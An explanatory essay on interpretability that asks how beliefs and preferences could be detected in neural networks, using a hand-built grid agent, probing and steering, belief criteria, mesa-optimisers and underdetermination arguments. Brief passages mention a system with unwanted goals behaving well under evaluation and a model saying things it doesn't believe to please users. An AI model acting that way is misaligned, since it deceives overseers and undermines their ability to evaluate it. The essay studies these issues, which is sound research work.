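# Detecting beliefs and preferences inside a neural network

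## Belief, preference, weights and activations: the basic ideas

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training, rather than on rules that someone wrote. The networks behind chatbots and game-playing systems contain millions or billions of these numbers, and the people who train them usually can't tell what the numbers do by looking at them. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work this out. Some study whether a network contains structures that function as beliefs, by tracking how things are, or as preferences, by ranking outcomes and guiding choices.

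Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough. A network might represent a war because its input reports one or because a war is its goal, and anyone responsible for the system would want to know which. Whether a network can literally believe or want anything is controversial, so Chalmers uses a broader notion, the generalised propositional attitude, which doesn't require a mind. Even a thermostat has such attitudes, since it registers that the room is at 60 degrees and works towards 70. The terms "belief-like structure" and "preference-like structure" don't require a mind either.

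### Belief and desire

A proposition is what a sentence expresses, for instance that the cheese is in the right-hand square. Belief and desire are both attitudes to propositions, and one person can believe the same proposition that another only wants to be true. Philosophers commonly distinguish the two by their direction of fit, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* cites Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 work for this idea. A belief should match the world, so if the cheese turns out to be on the left, the belief that it is on the right is false and should be given up. But someone who wants the cheese on the right and finds it on the left has made no mistake, and the world would have to change to satisfy the desire.

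Belief and preference both come in degrees. Credence is degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain thinks there is a one-in-four chance of rain. Utility is a number for how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. As Chalmers points out, wanting has no obvious absolute scale, so a utility is meaningful only relative to the utilities of other outcomes.

An agent tends to do what it believes will bring about what it wants, and Chalmers thinks this principle is plausibly part of what believing and desiring are. In the numerical version, each possible result of an action has a utility, which is multiplied by the agent's credence that the action will lead to that result. The sum of these products is the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

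An action on its own doesn't reveal what someone believes or wants. A man who walks to the fridge may want a drink and believe there is one inside, or he may want to avoid drink and believe the fridge holds only food. Inaction doesn't reveal beliefs or desires either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and won't go shopping. She still has the desire, since she would get a mango if it were more convenient.

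### A network small enough to check by hand

Imagine an agent on a grid one square high and three squares wide. The agent stands in the middle, a piece of cheese lies either to its left or to its right, and a lamp is on or off. The agent gets one move. Its network receives three inputs: L is 1 if the sensors show cheese on the left and 0 otherwise, R does the same for the right, and "lamp" is 1 when the lamp is on. From these the network computes two intermediate numbers:

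a1 = R − L + 2 × lamp

a2 = R − L − 2 × lamp

It then computes a score for each move, and the agent makes the move with the higher score:

score for right = 2 + a1 + a2

score for left = 2 − a1 − a2

The *weights* are the twelve fixed numbers in these formulas. Six connect the inputs to a1 and a2, four connect a1 and a2 to the scores, and the other two are the constant 2 in each score. Training normally sets the weights, but these were picked by hand to be readable. The *activations* are a1 and a2, which have no values until the network receives an input. Real networks also pass their intermediate numbers through a non-linear function, which this one leaves out. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares weights to a program's compiled code and activations to the contents of its memory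 while it runs.

Suppose the cheese is on the right and the lamp is on. Then a1 is 3 and a2 is −1, the scores are 4 for right and 0 for left, and the agent goes right. The sum of the two activations reliably indicates which side the cheese is on, because it is 2 whenever the cheese is on the right and −2 whenever it is on the left. Neither activation is reliable by itself. For example, a1 is 1 both when the cheese is on the right with the lamp off and when it is on the left with the lamp on.

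We can treat the two activations as the coordinates of a point. Moving the cheese from left to right always shifts that point by (2, 2), whether the lamp is on or off. Researchers use *direction* to mean a vector in the space of activations along which some property varies, so (2, 2) is the direction for the cheese's position. Switching the lamp on shifts the point by (2, −2), which is the direction for the lamp.

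A researcher who had never seen the formulas could find these directions with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a property from activations. She would run the network on many inputs, note where the cheese was each time, and fit the probe to the recorded activations. The probe would learn to add a1 and a2 and check the sign. She could also train a probe for the lamp, which would learn to subtract a2 from a1. Both probes would be perfectly accurate, but the lamp doesn't affect either score, because its two contributions cancel. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

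*Steering* tests whether the network uses the information in its activations. The researcher adds a direction to the activations during a run and checks whether the output changes. With the cheese on the right, adding (−2, −2) gives exactly the activations that cheese on the left would have produced, and the agent goes left. Adding the lamp's direction doesn't change the scores. The sum a1 + a2 therefore both tracks the cheese and affects the move, which makes it a fair candidate for a belief-like structure, though there are other criteria to check.

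The preference is further along in the network. A square with cheese gets a score of 4 and an empty square gets 0, and these scores behave as utilities. If blurred sensors give activations of 0.75 for R and 0.25 for L, which sum to 1, the scores for going right and left are 3 and 1. The score for going right is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0, which is the expected utility of that move at a credence of 0.75. Raising both constants from 2 to 12 would add 10 to every score without changing any choice, so only relative utilities matter.

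To reverse the ranking, we change the sign of the four weights that connect the activations to the scores. An empty square now gets 4 and the cheese gets 0. The table compares this change with the other ways of sending the agent left. The lamp is on in every case.

| Case | Activations (a1, a2) | Weights | Scores (right, left) | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on the right | (3, −1) | original | 4, 0 | right |
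| Cheese moves to the left | (1, −3) | original | 0, 4 | left |
| Cheese on the right, ranking reversed | (3, −1) | four signs changed | 0, 4 | left |
| Cheese on the right, activations steered | (1, −3) after the edit | original | 0, 4 | left |

Moving the cheese changes the agent's activations but not its weights. If the ranking is reversed, the agent still registers the cheese as before but heads the other way.

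Trained networks are messier, but the same manoeuvre has worked on one. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes containing cheese. The network has 3.5 million weights. About halfway through it, they found that 11 of the 128 sets of activations track the cheese's position. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage to a high value often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze. This gave only partial control, as some squares were hard to target. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also register the cheese's position in other ways.

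Not every property has to lie along a straight direction. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigate grids written as text. They trained probes to recover the contents of each square from the model's activations. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe, which looks for directions, got 39.1% of squares right, while a small non-linear network used as a probe got 75.7%.

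### Standing and active attitudes

People still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep. Chalmers calls such a belief dispositional, and he calls a belief that is active at a given moment occurrent. Plainer terms are "standing" and "active". He divides desires in the same way. He suggests that in a neural network, standing beliefs and desires would lie in the weights and active ones in the activations.

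The grid agent fits this quite well. Its ranking of cheese above an empty square is stored in the weights even when the network is off, and becomes active as a pair of scores when the network runs. The cheese's current location appears only in the activations, so no one could learn it by studying the twelve weights.

To have a standing belief about the cheese, the agent would need to have been trained differently. If the trainers had always put the cheese on the right, the agent might have learned to ignore its sensors, with both activations fixed at 1 so that their sum is 2 on every input. Something like "the cheese is on the right" would then be stored in the weights, and the agent would go right even if the cheese were moved to the left. But it would be just as natural to say that this agent has no belief about the cheese and a preference for the right-hand square, since its weights and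 activations fit both descriptions equally well.

A standing belief is better understood as something the weights would make active, given a suitable input, than as a sentence stored in them. Chalmers observes that a system that believes one proposition arguably also has a standing belief in every "this or that" statement with that proposition as one part, and there are infinitely many of those, too many to store one by one.

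### Behaviour, activations and weights

A claim about what a network believes or prefers can be based on its behaviour, its activations during a run, or its weights before any run. Philosophers made a similar distinction about people in the 1970s. According to Chalmers, Donald Davidson wanted to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, while David Lewis was willing to use any physical fact about the person, including what happens inside them.

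Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect, but a single trial settles little, since three different causes in the table all send the agent left. Repeating the trial with the cheese in different positions helps, because the original agent follows the cheese and the reversed agent avoids it. Even so, these trials don't reveal what is inside the agent. The grid agent has only four possible situations when its sensors are clear, so a list of four rows, each pairing a situation with a move, would match its behaviour in all of them without any separate part for the cheese's location or for the ranking. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats such look-up tables as the obvious obstacle to inferring structure from behaviour. It suggests limiting the size of the program, because a table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations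 and the number of rows grows exponentially with time. That seems right for large tasks, but it requires knowing something about the program itself as well as its behaviour.

An agent's behaviour also reflects both its goals and its abilities, which makes them hard to tell apart. An agent that misses a target may not be pursuing it, or may be wrong about where the target is. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by judging each of the model's moves against both the real grid and the map that their probe had decoded. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the decoded map. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since there are only four possible moves, but the result gives some support to the idea that many of the errors were sensible moves based on an inaccurate map.

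This evidence comes from activations, so getting it requires running the model. It depends on which inputs the researchers chose, and they had to know the right answers for those inputs to train the probe. It also may not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. When Arghal and colleagues edited activations at a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had decoded the map, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they edited all the layers at once, at particular other points in the text.

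Weights are available before the network has processed anything. For the grid agent they are enough to establish the ranking, because the weights from a1 and a2 to the score for going right are positive. This inference also depends on knowing that a1 + a2 follows the cheese sensors, which the formulas show. Olah points out that a weight has no meaning to a reader who doesn't understand the activations it connects. Someone who had the twelve weights but didn't know which input was the cheese and which the lamp could tell only that the agent favours the side where some input is high, not that it favours cheese. Tracing twelve weights takes a minute, but tracing billions is a research problem.

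Researchers might still want to examine the weights, because no one can run a network on every possible input, and the weights are, as Olah says, a finite description of what it will do on all of them. A preference that becomes active only in rare circumstances may not show up in the runs researchers try. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with unwanted goals might behave well under evaluation because doing so serves those goals. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to run at all would also want evidence that doesn't require running it.

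## What would count as a belief or a preference inside a network

In the grid agent, the sum a1 + a2 tracks the cheese and affects the move, which made it a candidate for a belief-like structure. Many theories of what inner states represent are based on these two ideas, which Chalmers calls information and use.

On an information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. For example, some neurons represent edges at a particular angle because they fire when such an edge is in view. Some philosophers count correlations that held while the creature evolved or the network trained, and others count those that hold now. Probes provide evidence about what a state correlates with. On a use principle, what a state represents depends on what it causes, which researchers can test by steering. If boosting an activation makes a system talk about cats or go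 looking for them, that is some evidence that the activation represents cats.

Few theorists expect either principle alone to explain what a state represents. According to Chalmers, information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, presumably because there is no addition in the surroundings for a state to correlate with. Use works better for abstract concepts, but it often leaves several interpretations open. On the most popular theories, content also depends on the system's environment.

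The philosopher Jacqueline Harding adds that a representation must be able to be wrong. This rules out smoke, which carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) summarises her conditions for representing linguistic properties, such as whether a word is singular or plural, as information, use and misrepresentation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein) describes a test in which a language model, a network trained to predict the next word, reads "I ate these" and should then give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". The information condition holds if a probe can detect from the activations for "these" that the word is plural. The use condition holds if editing those activations from plural to singular makes "apple" more likely. The edit also produces a misrepresentation, because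 the activations now indicate a singular word when the model has read a plural one.

A network can represent a claim without believing it, just as a person can read that Paris is in Spain without accepting it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses along with other information to determine what it writes.

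### Four criteria for belief

Economists can measure a person's confidence by offering her bets, but this may not work with a language model, which can't collect winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, see and edit everything inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like structure: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a structure meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

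An *accurate* structure is right on most questions where the model ought to know the answer. People credit a model with beliefs partly to explain why it performs so well, and a true-or-false tag that is wrong half the time can't explain that.

If the structure encodes credences, a scoring rule can grade them. Under the Brier rule, someone who announces a credence of x scores 1 − (1 − x)² if the claim turns out to be true and 1 − x² if it turns out to be false. If her real credence is p, her expected score is

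p × (1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p) × (1 − x²)

The expected score is highest when the announced credence x equals the real credence p. If p is 0.75, announcing 0.75 gives an expected score of 0.8125, while exaggerating to 1 or cautiously announcing 0.5 gives 0.75. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

A developer could train a model on nothing but falsehoods, so it might be fairer to ask only that the model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data. Herrmann and Levinstein think this standard is defensible but impractical. It is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet, and much easier to check whether its answers are true.

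Testing for accuracy rules out structures unrelated to truth, but not those that track something correlated with it. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, so they can't use claims like "humans have free will" or "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". On settled questions, the true claims also tend to be the ones that are easy to verify online, that scientists accept and that most Westerners believe, so a structure that tracks any of these properties would score about as well as one that tracks truth. One set of probes that researchers had selected for accuracy alone stopped working on sentences containing "not".

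A *coherent* structure assigns compatible truth values or credences to related claims. It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and if it encodes credences, a credence of 0.9 in a claim should go with 0.1 in its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein also want a structure that assigns values to "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" to assign one to the two sentences joined by "and". Requiring coherence excludes structures that respond to wording rather than to the state of affairs. Coherence can also be tested without knowing the right answers. For example, no one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the credences in those two possibilities should still add up to 1.

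Coherence is a weak test because a structure that tracked a consistent piece of fiction would also pass it. The claims that hold in the fiction obey logic as strictly as those that hold in reality.

A *uniform* structure can be read in the same way whatever the subject. In the grid agent, a1 is not uniform. A value of 1 means "left" when the lamp is on and "right" when it is off, so a researcher who studied a1 alone could read the cheese's position perfectly, but only while the lamp stayed the same. The sum a1 + a2 means the same thing whether the lamp is on or off.

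Researchers need uniformity because they train probes on questions whose answers they know, then want to use them on questions whose answers they don't. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion partly reflects what is useful to the interpreter. A model might track truth in one way for cities and another for numbers, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single structure for them. Herrmann and Levinstein mention weak evidence that real models are somewhat like this. Such a model could still meet the criterion if someone found a general rule for where it keeps each kind of belief, because a decoding that followed the rule would count as uniform. Uniformity alone is weak evidence of belief, though, since a probe for sentence length might also work on every subject.

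The lamp's direction in the grid agent fails the *use* criterion, which requires a structure to help determine the output in the way a belief would. Nothing the agent does depends on that direction. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers pushed the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence of use.

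Without such evidence, a probe may be computing the information itself rather than reading it from the model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a model that is given a list of moves in a board game. If the activations only preserved the list, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and compute the position of the pieces, even if the model had never done so.

It is harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses a grammatical feature. When researchers edit a model's representation of a noun from plural to singular, they know which next word to expect. The effect of a belief depends on what else is going on in the model, since a liar and an honest speaker can use the same true belief to say opposite things. An edit can also change the output without changing a belief. Steering along a direction that only made the word "true" more likely to appear would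 reverse the model's verdicts, even though the direction needn't track anything about the world.

The four criteria exclude far more together than separately, but even all four may not be enough. A structure that tracks what most people believe could be accurate on settled questions, fairly coherent and fairly uniform, and it would be very useful to a network that predicts what people write. To rule it out, researchers would need questions that most people get wrong but whose correct answers the model has had a chance to learn.

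Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be coherent over time. On the standard Bayesian view, someone who learns E should set her credence in each claim to her earlier credence in that claim given E. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it would have to make these updates in its activations, during a single conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein thought the available methods were too immature to support a criterion based on such updates.

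### Objectives that guide a search

The four criteria don't apply directly to preferences, because a preference can't be accurate or inaccurate. Proposals about preferences focus on how an internal structure steers the network's choices.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set a strict standard by calling a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective that it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. Similarly, training optimises image classifiers to make few errors, but the classifiers generally don't optimise anything themselves.

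A network could learn to run a planning algorithm, which predicts the results of various plans and selects one that leads to a desired outcome. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and they call the objective it uses in its search its mesa-objective. They distinguish this from its behavioural objective, the one an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, because anyone can write a function that equals 1 if the system does what it does and 0 otherwise. Even a bottle cap perfectly maximises such a function, so finding one isn't useful.

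The internal objective matters most when circumstances change. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It earns the same rewards in training whether its objective is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it would go to a door if it had the first objective and to the furniture if it had the second. Someone who could read the objective inside the agent would know where it would go before putting it in the new maze.

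This definition leaves out many systems that seem to have preferences. The grid agent probably isn't an optimiser by this standard, because it only takes the higher of two scores, much as an image classifier picks the label with the highest score. Yet it plainly ranks cheese above an empty square. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

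A looser definition doesn't require search and defines an agent's objective as whatever internal information it uses to distinguish actions that lead to its target from actions that don't. The evaluation function of a chess program qualifies, and so does the stored number that a thermostat compares with the room's temperature. This definition also gives researchers something to look for with probes. If an agent seeks cheese, the part of the network that selects its actions should contain information about where the cheese is, but it need not contain information about objects that don't affect the choice.

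The definition is too broad because it also includes beliefs. The grid agent needs a1 + a2 to distinguish good moves from bad ones, so the sum counts as part of its objective, even though it only represents the cheese's position. A researcher who found only the sum would know that the agent's choices depend on the cheese, but not whether the agent seeks or avoids it.

### Finding a goal by changing it

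Another way to locate a goal is to ask how much of a system would have to change for it to pursue something else equally well. A construction company given a new blueprint will build a different house with the same skills. A ball on a slope also comes to rest in a predictable place, but changing that place requires reshaping the slope. By this criterion, a network's goal is the smallest set of weights that can be changed to redirect the network without making it less skilled.

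We can try this on the grid agent. Changing the sign of four weights made it go to the empty square, but changing two is enough. If both weights that lead to the score for going right become −3, right scores −4 and left scores 0 when the cheese is on the right, and right scores 8 and left scores 4 when it is on the left. The agent then reaches the empty square every time, which no change to a single weight achieves. The goal would therefore consist of two of the twelve weights.

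Another pair also works. In the formula for a1, we could instead change the weight on R from 1 to −3 and the weight on L from −1 to 3. The sum a1 + a2 is then −2 when the cheese is on the right and 2 when it is on the left, and again the agent always reaches the empty square. But this time the ranking hasn't changed. The agent registers the cheese on the wrong side and heads there. So an edit can redirect an agent by changing either what functions as a belief or what functions as a preference.

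The condition about loss of skill should help distinguish beliefs from preferences in larger networks. If a network also used the cheese's position to describe the room or to avoid tripping over the cheese, a change that made it misplace the cheese would spoil those tasks, whereas one that reversed the ranking wouldn't. Checking this would usually require running the altered network on many tasks, though with twelve weights we can work everything out from the formulas. It is also unclear what counts as a small change, because a change that is simple to describe may alter many weights slightly.

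All three criteria suit a system with one goal better than a system with many. Suppose a network's behaviour comes from several drives, each active only in certain contexts. It approaches nearby cheese, heads for the top right-hand corner when no cheese is in view, and turns back at dead ends. This network doesn't meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't search for plans that score well on an objective. It can meet the looser definition one drive at a time, since each drive requires information about its own target. It partly meets the retargeting criterion, because changing one drive redirects the network in some contexts but not others. Someone would have to change all the drives to make it pursue a new target in every context.

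This network seems to have preferences, since it reliably goes to nearby cheese, but it has no single preference from which someone could predict its behaviour in a new context. A search for one central objective would find nothing in such a network, and that wouldn't show that the network was harmless or aimless.

### Attitudes as patterns in behaviour

The criteria so far all assume that there is something inside the network to find, an assumption interpretationists reject. They hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, attribute this view to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, among others, and consider what it implies for language models.

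We can judge an explanation by its accuracy, the range of circumstances in which it makes predictions, and how easily we can derive them. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict when it will want to, and gravity gives much better predictions. But wants and beliefs do help us predict what a person buying coffee will do. If we suppose that she wants coffee and believes the café sells it, we can predict that she won't want more after several cups and may well be back tomorrow. Atomic physics would in principle be more accurate, but no one could use it to predict when a friend will want coffee.

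There are good reasons to hold this view. Ancient people correctly attributed beliefs and desires to one another, though they were quite mistaken about the body. Aliens with nothing like a brain could presumably have beliefs if they behaved much as we do. And our confidence that other people have beliefs doesn't depend on neuroscience, though it should if beliefs depend on a particular kind of inner structure.

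Lederman and Mahowald apply the same reasoning to a language model that has read that Lu is a professor of French history. Asked about Lu, the model may say that she teaches, does research and reads French. Explaining these answers by the training data and billions of weights would be correct but unmanageable. It is far easier to suppose that the model has some general beliefs about French history professors and believes Lu is one. Even if the model invents a job for Lu at Harvard, attributing a belief to it helps predict that it will put her office in Cambridge. If its answers about everything were wildly inconsistent, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

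Interpretationists don't think a system has beliefs or preferences just because someone imagines it does. Lederman and Mahowald suppose that ELIZA, an early chatbot, fools someone for an hour. They argue that the person would be wrong to credit ELIZA with beliefs, because treating it as a look-up table predicts its behaviour better, including its mistakes. That explanation is about what is inside ELIZA. So even if interpretationists don't require a particular inner structure, facts about a system's inner structure can still provide a better explanation of its behaviour than beliefs do.

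Goldstein and Levinstein think unstable behaviour may be the most serious threat to the interpretationist case for language models. A small change in the wording of a question can produce a very different answer, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a unified goal. One response is that each conversation involves a separate agent, so an agent playing chess in one conversation has no interest in the poetry written by an agent in another. Another is that the model might have a stable goal of pleasing the user, and its varying answers could show that it says things it doesn't believe. This second response looks risky without further evidence, because a sufficiently vague goal would fit almost any answer.

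Newer systems that carry out long tasks, such as writing and debugging software, give interpretationists more behaviour to explain. They break a task into parts, test the results and try something else when a plan fails, and it is natural to describe this in terms of beliefs and intentions. But Goldstein and Levinstein list several complications. Users supply the goals, each session typically starts without memories of the last, and training, developers' instructions and users' requests all shape the behaviour with no clear order of priority. If the result is a mix of competing tendencies, the case for attributing desires is weaker.

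They contrast interpretationism with representationalism, the view that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. They suspect that representationalists will find the question easier to settle, because we have limited behavioural evidence about models but complete access to their internals. That seems right. The two camps also disagree less in practice than one might expect, because interpretationists care about what a system would do in untested situations, and examining its internals is one way to find out. Interpretationists wouldn't count something as a preference if it never affected behaviour under any circumstances, and it would also fail the test of use.

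### Measuring goals from behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues have tried to measure goal-directedness without looking for a goal inside the system. Under their definition, a decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict it by assuming that it maximises that function. The measure is lowest for an agent that acts at random and highest for one that always takes the only optimal action. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes and criticises this definition.

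For example, the hypothesis that the grid agent seeks cheese predicts all of its moves. If the agent tossed a coin instead, the same hypothesis would be right half the time, no better than guessing. For the agent with the reversed ranking, the cheese hypothesis is always wrong, and the hypothesis that it seeks empty squares predicts every move. In practice, researchers would try various utility functions and see how well each one predicts the agent's behaviour.

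Rajcic and Søgaard first consider a maze with no cheese in it. Every route is equally good for an agent that wants cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as trying to find some. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards a utility function it can't affect, so the score in this maze is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, so the measure treats every behaviour in the maze alike. This objection doesn't seem very damaging, because a maze without cheese offers no behavioural evidence about whether an agent wants cheese, and researchers can add some and test again.

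Their example of a stone in place of the mouse shows again why it is hard to tell goals apart from abilities. A stone that wanted cheese would behave just like one that didn't, because neither can move. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a proposal by Everitt and colleagues that might help, which is to measure an agent's abilities separately and then compare its behaviour with the best that an agent with those abilities could do.

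Their questions about how to specify a goal are harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. A tennis player who wins may have wanted to win, or to win by a certain margin. Each description gives a different utility function, and many of these predict the same behaviour in any given test. Further tests, such as swapping in a different kind of cheese, can rule some out, but there is always a finer distinction that nobody has tested. Rajcic and Søgaard think that attempts to find goals inside a network face the same problem.

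They also object that the measure deals with one agent in surroundings that don't respond to it. When two mice compete for the same cheese, what each should do depends on what the other will do. If the second mouse sees the first walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle such cases in principle, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

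Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. The second claim is fair, but the first doesn't follow from it, because two researchers who use the same model of the maze and the same utility function will get the same score. The objections do establish that a high score doesn't identify one goal as the agent's real one.

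### Beliefs without separable parts

The philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made a more radical challenge at the end of the 1980s. They argued that common sense treats beliefs as separate items. A person can acquire or lose one belief while keeping most of the others, and if two of her beliefs could each explain an action, there is a fact about which one caused it. Suppose a woman leaves home with an umbrella. She believes that it will rain and that her neighbour wants the umbrella back. She may have taken it for only one of these reasons.

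A network may learn many facts and store them all in the same weights. Each weight then contributes to many of its answers, and no group of weights holds only one fact. Teaching the network another fact may shift weights throughout. All those weights take part when it answers a question, so it seems to make no sense to ask which stored fact was responsible. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs in the common-sense meaning of the word.

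Chalmers cites this argument as a challenge to his own position that a system can have propositional attitudes without being built around them. Such a system needs neither sentences in an internal language nor components that correspond to belief and desire. Even if people turned out to have neither, he says, we would go on using beliefs and desires to explain one another, and the same goes for AI systems.

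This is a good reply to the claim that there would be no beliefs, and interpretationists would agree with it. But it does not refute the argument's premise, which matters to anyone who wants to find or remove a particular belief in a network. If a network's beliefs are not stored in separable parts, its behaviour may still justify saying that it believes something, but no one could locate that belief or delete it without disturbing others.

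Whether real networks are like that is an empirical question, and it isn't settled by the fact that they spread information around. In the grid agent, the cheese's position is spread over both activations and mixed with the state of the lamp, yet the two directions separate them completely. However, this example involves active states, while Ramsey, Stich and Garon were concerned with stored ones.

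Chalmers describes an experiment on stored facts by Meng and colleagues that had mixed results. They traced a language model's answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris largely to activity in a middle layer, then altered that layer so that the model put the tower in Rome. The change carried over to related outputs, such as advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that something like a single belief had changed. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", the altered model didn't supply the Eiffel Tower, so the change worked only for prompts that started from the tower.

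## Formal reasons why many descriptions fit the same network

Several incompatible descriptions of a network may fit all possible evidence, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. More evidence of the same kind therefore doesn't always help, though more experiments might settle whether the model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome had changed a single belief. In some cases, underdetermination follows from a few lines of algebra.

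### Trading belief against preference

Suppose Ann loses 1.5 units of utility by carrying an umbrella, and staying dry in the rain is worth 10 to her. If her credence in rain is 0.2, she expects a benefit of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she takes the umbrella. Ben loses the same amount by carrying one, but his credence in rain is 0.5 and staying dry is worth only 4 to him. He also expects a benefit of 2 and takes the umbrella. Varying the loss wouldn't distinguish them, because both would take the umbrella at any loss below 2 and leave it at any loss above 2.

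A forecast might reveal the difference between Ann and Ben. Suppose they hear one that is two-thirds as likely before a rainy day as before a dry one. Ann's credence in rain falls to 1/7 and Ben's to 0.4. Ann now expects a benefit of about 1.43 from taking the umbrella, so she leaves it at home, while Ben expects 1.6 and still takes it.

But no forecast can separate Ann from Cal, who has a credence of 0.5, a cost of 2.4 and a benefit of 5.8. We can get his numbers from hers with a general recipe. Let p(s) be the credence in a state s, such as rain, and u(a,s) the utility of action a in that state. The expected utility of a is the sum of p(s)u(a,s) over all the states. Now pick any positive number k(s) for each state, multiply the credence by it and divide the utilities by it. The new credences have to add up to 1, so we also divide them by Z, the sum of p(s)k(s). The new expected utility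 is

Σ [p(s)k(s)/Z] × [u(a,s)/k(s)] = (1/Z) × Σ p(s)u(a,s)

This divides the expected utility of every action by the same positive number, so the ranking of actions stays the same. For Cal, k is 2.5 for rain and 0.625 for dry weather, which makes Z equal to 1. In the table, leaving the umbrella at home has a utility of 0 in both rain and dry weather.

| Person | Credence in rain | Utility of taking it (rain, dry) | Expected utility | After the forecast |
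|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.2 | 8.5, −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.07, leaves it |
| Ben | 0.5 | 2.5, −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.10, takes it |
| Cal | 0.5 | 3.4, −2.4 | 0.5 | −0.08, leaves it |

Evidence doesn't help choose between the descriptions, because Bayes' rule multiplies the credence in each state by the likelihood of the evidence in that state. The factor k(s) still multiplies the credence and divides the utility, so it cancels.

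Bets would reveal beliefs if we knew that a prize was worth as much to someone in the rain as in dry weather. Ann would then accept worse odds than Cal when betting on a dry day. For Cal to match all of Ann's bets, the same prize would have to be worth four times as much to him in dry weather as in rain. That would be odd, but their choices alone can't rule it out, so we have to assume something about preferences to measure beliefs.

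Inspecting weights and activations can distinguish networks that behave alike, but it may not show what scale their credences are on. One network might multiply an activation for rain by 8.5 and an activation for dry weather by −1.5, then add the results to get a score for taking the umbrella. A second network might have activations 2.5 and 0.625 times as large, with weights of 3.4 and −2.4, and so always compute the same score. A rain activation of 0.5 in the second network might be a credence of 0.5, or a credence of 0.2 on a different scale. A researcher could do two checks by running the network. She could check how often it rains when the activation has that value, if she is willing to assume that the network's credences are accurate. She could also check whether the same activation affects what the network says about the chance of rain.

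### Planners, rewards and simplicity

Ann, Ben and Cal each choose well given their own beliefs and preferences, but the problem gets worse if an agent may reason badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who already knows a person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split the policy into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases.

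Any reward function fits any policy, because we can pair the reward function with a planner that ignores it and produces that policy. For example, we could say the grid agent wants only to sit in the dark but is so confused that it keeps going to the cheese. We could also say it hates cheese and always picks the worst available move. In general, reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the policy unchanged.

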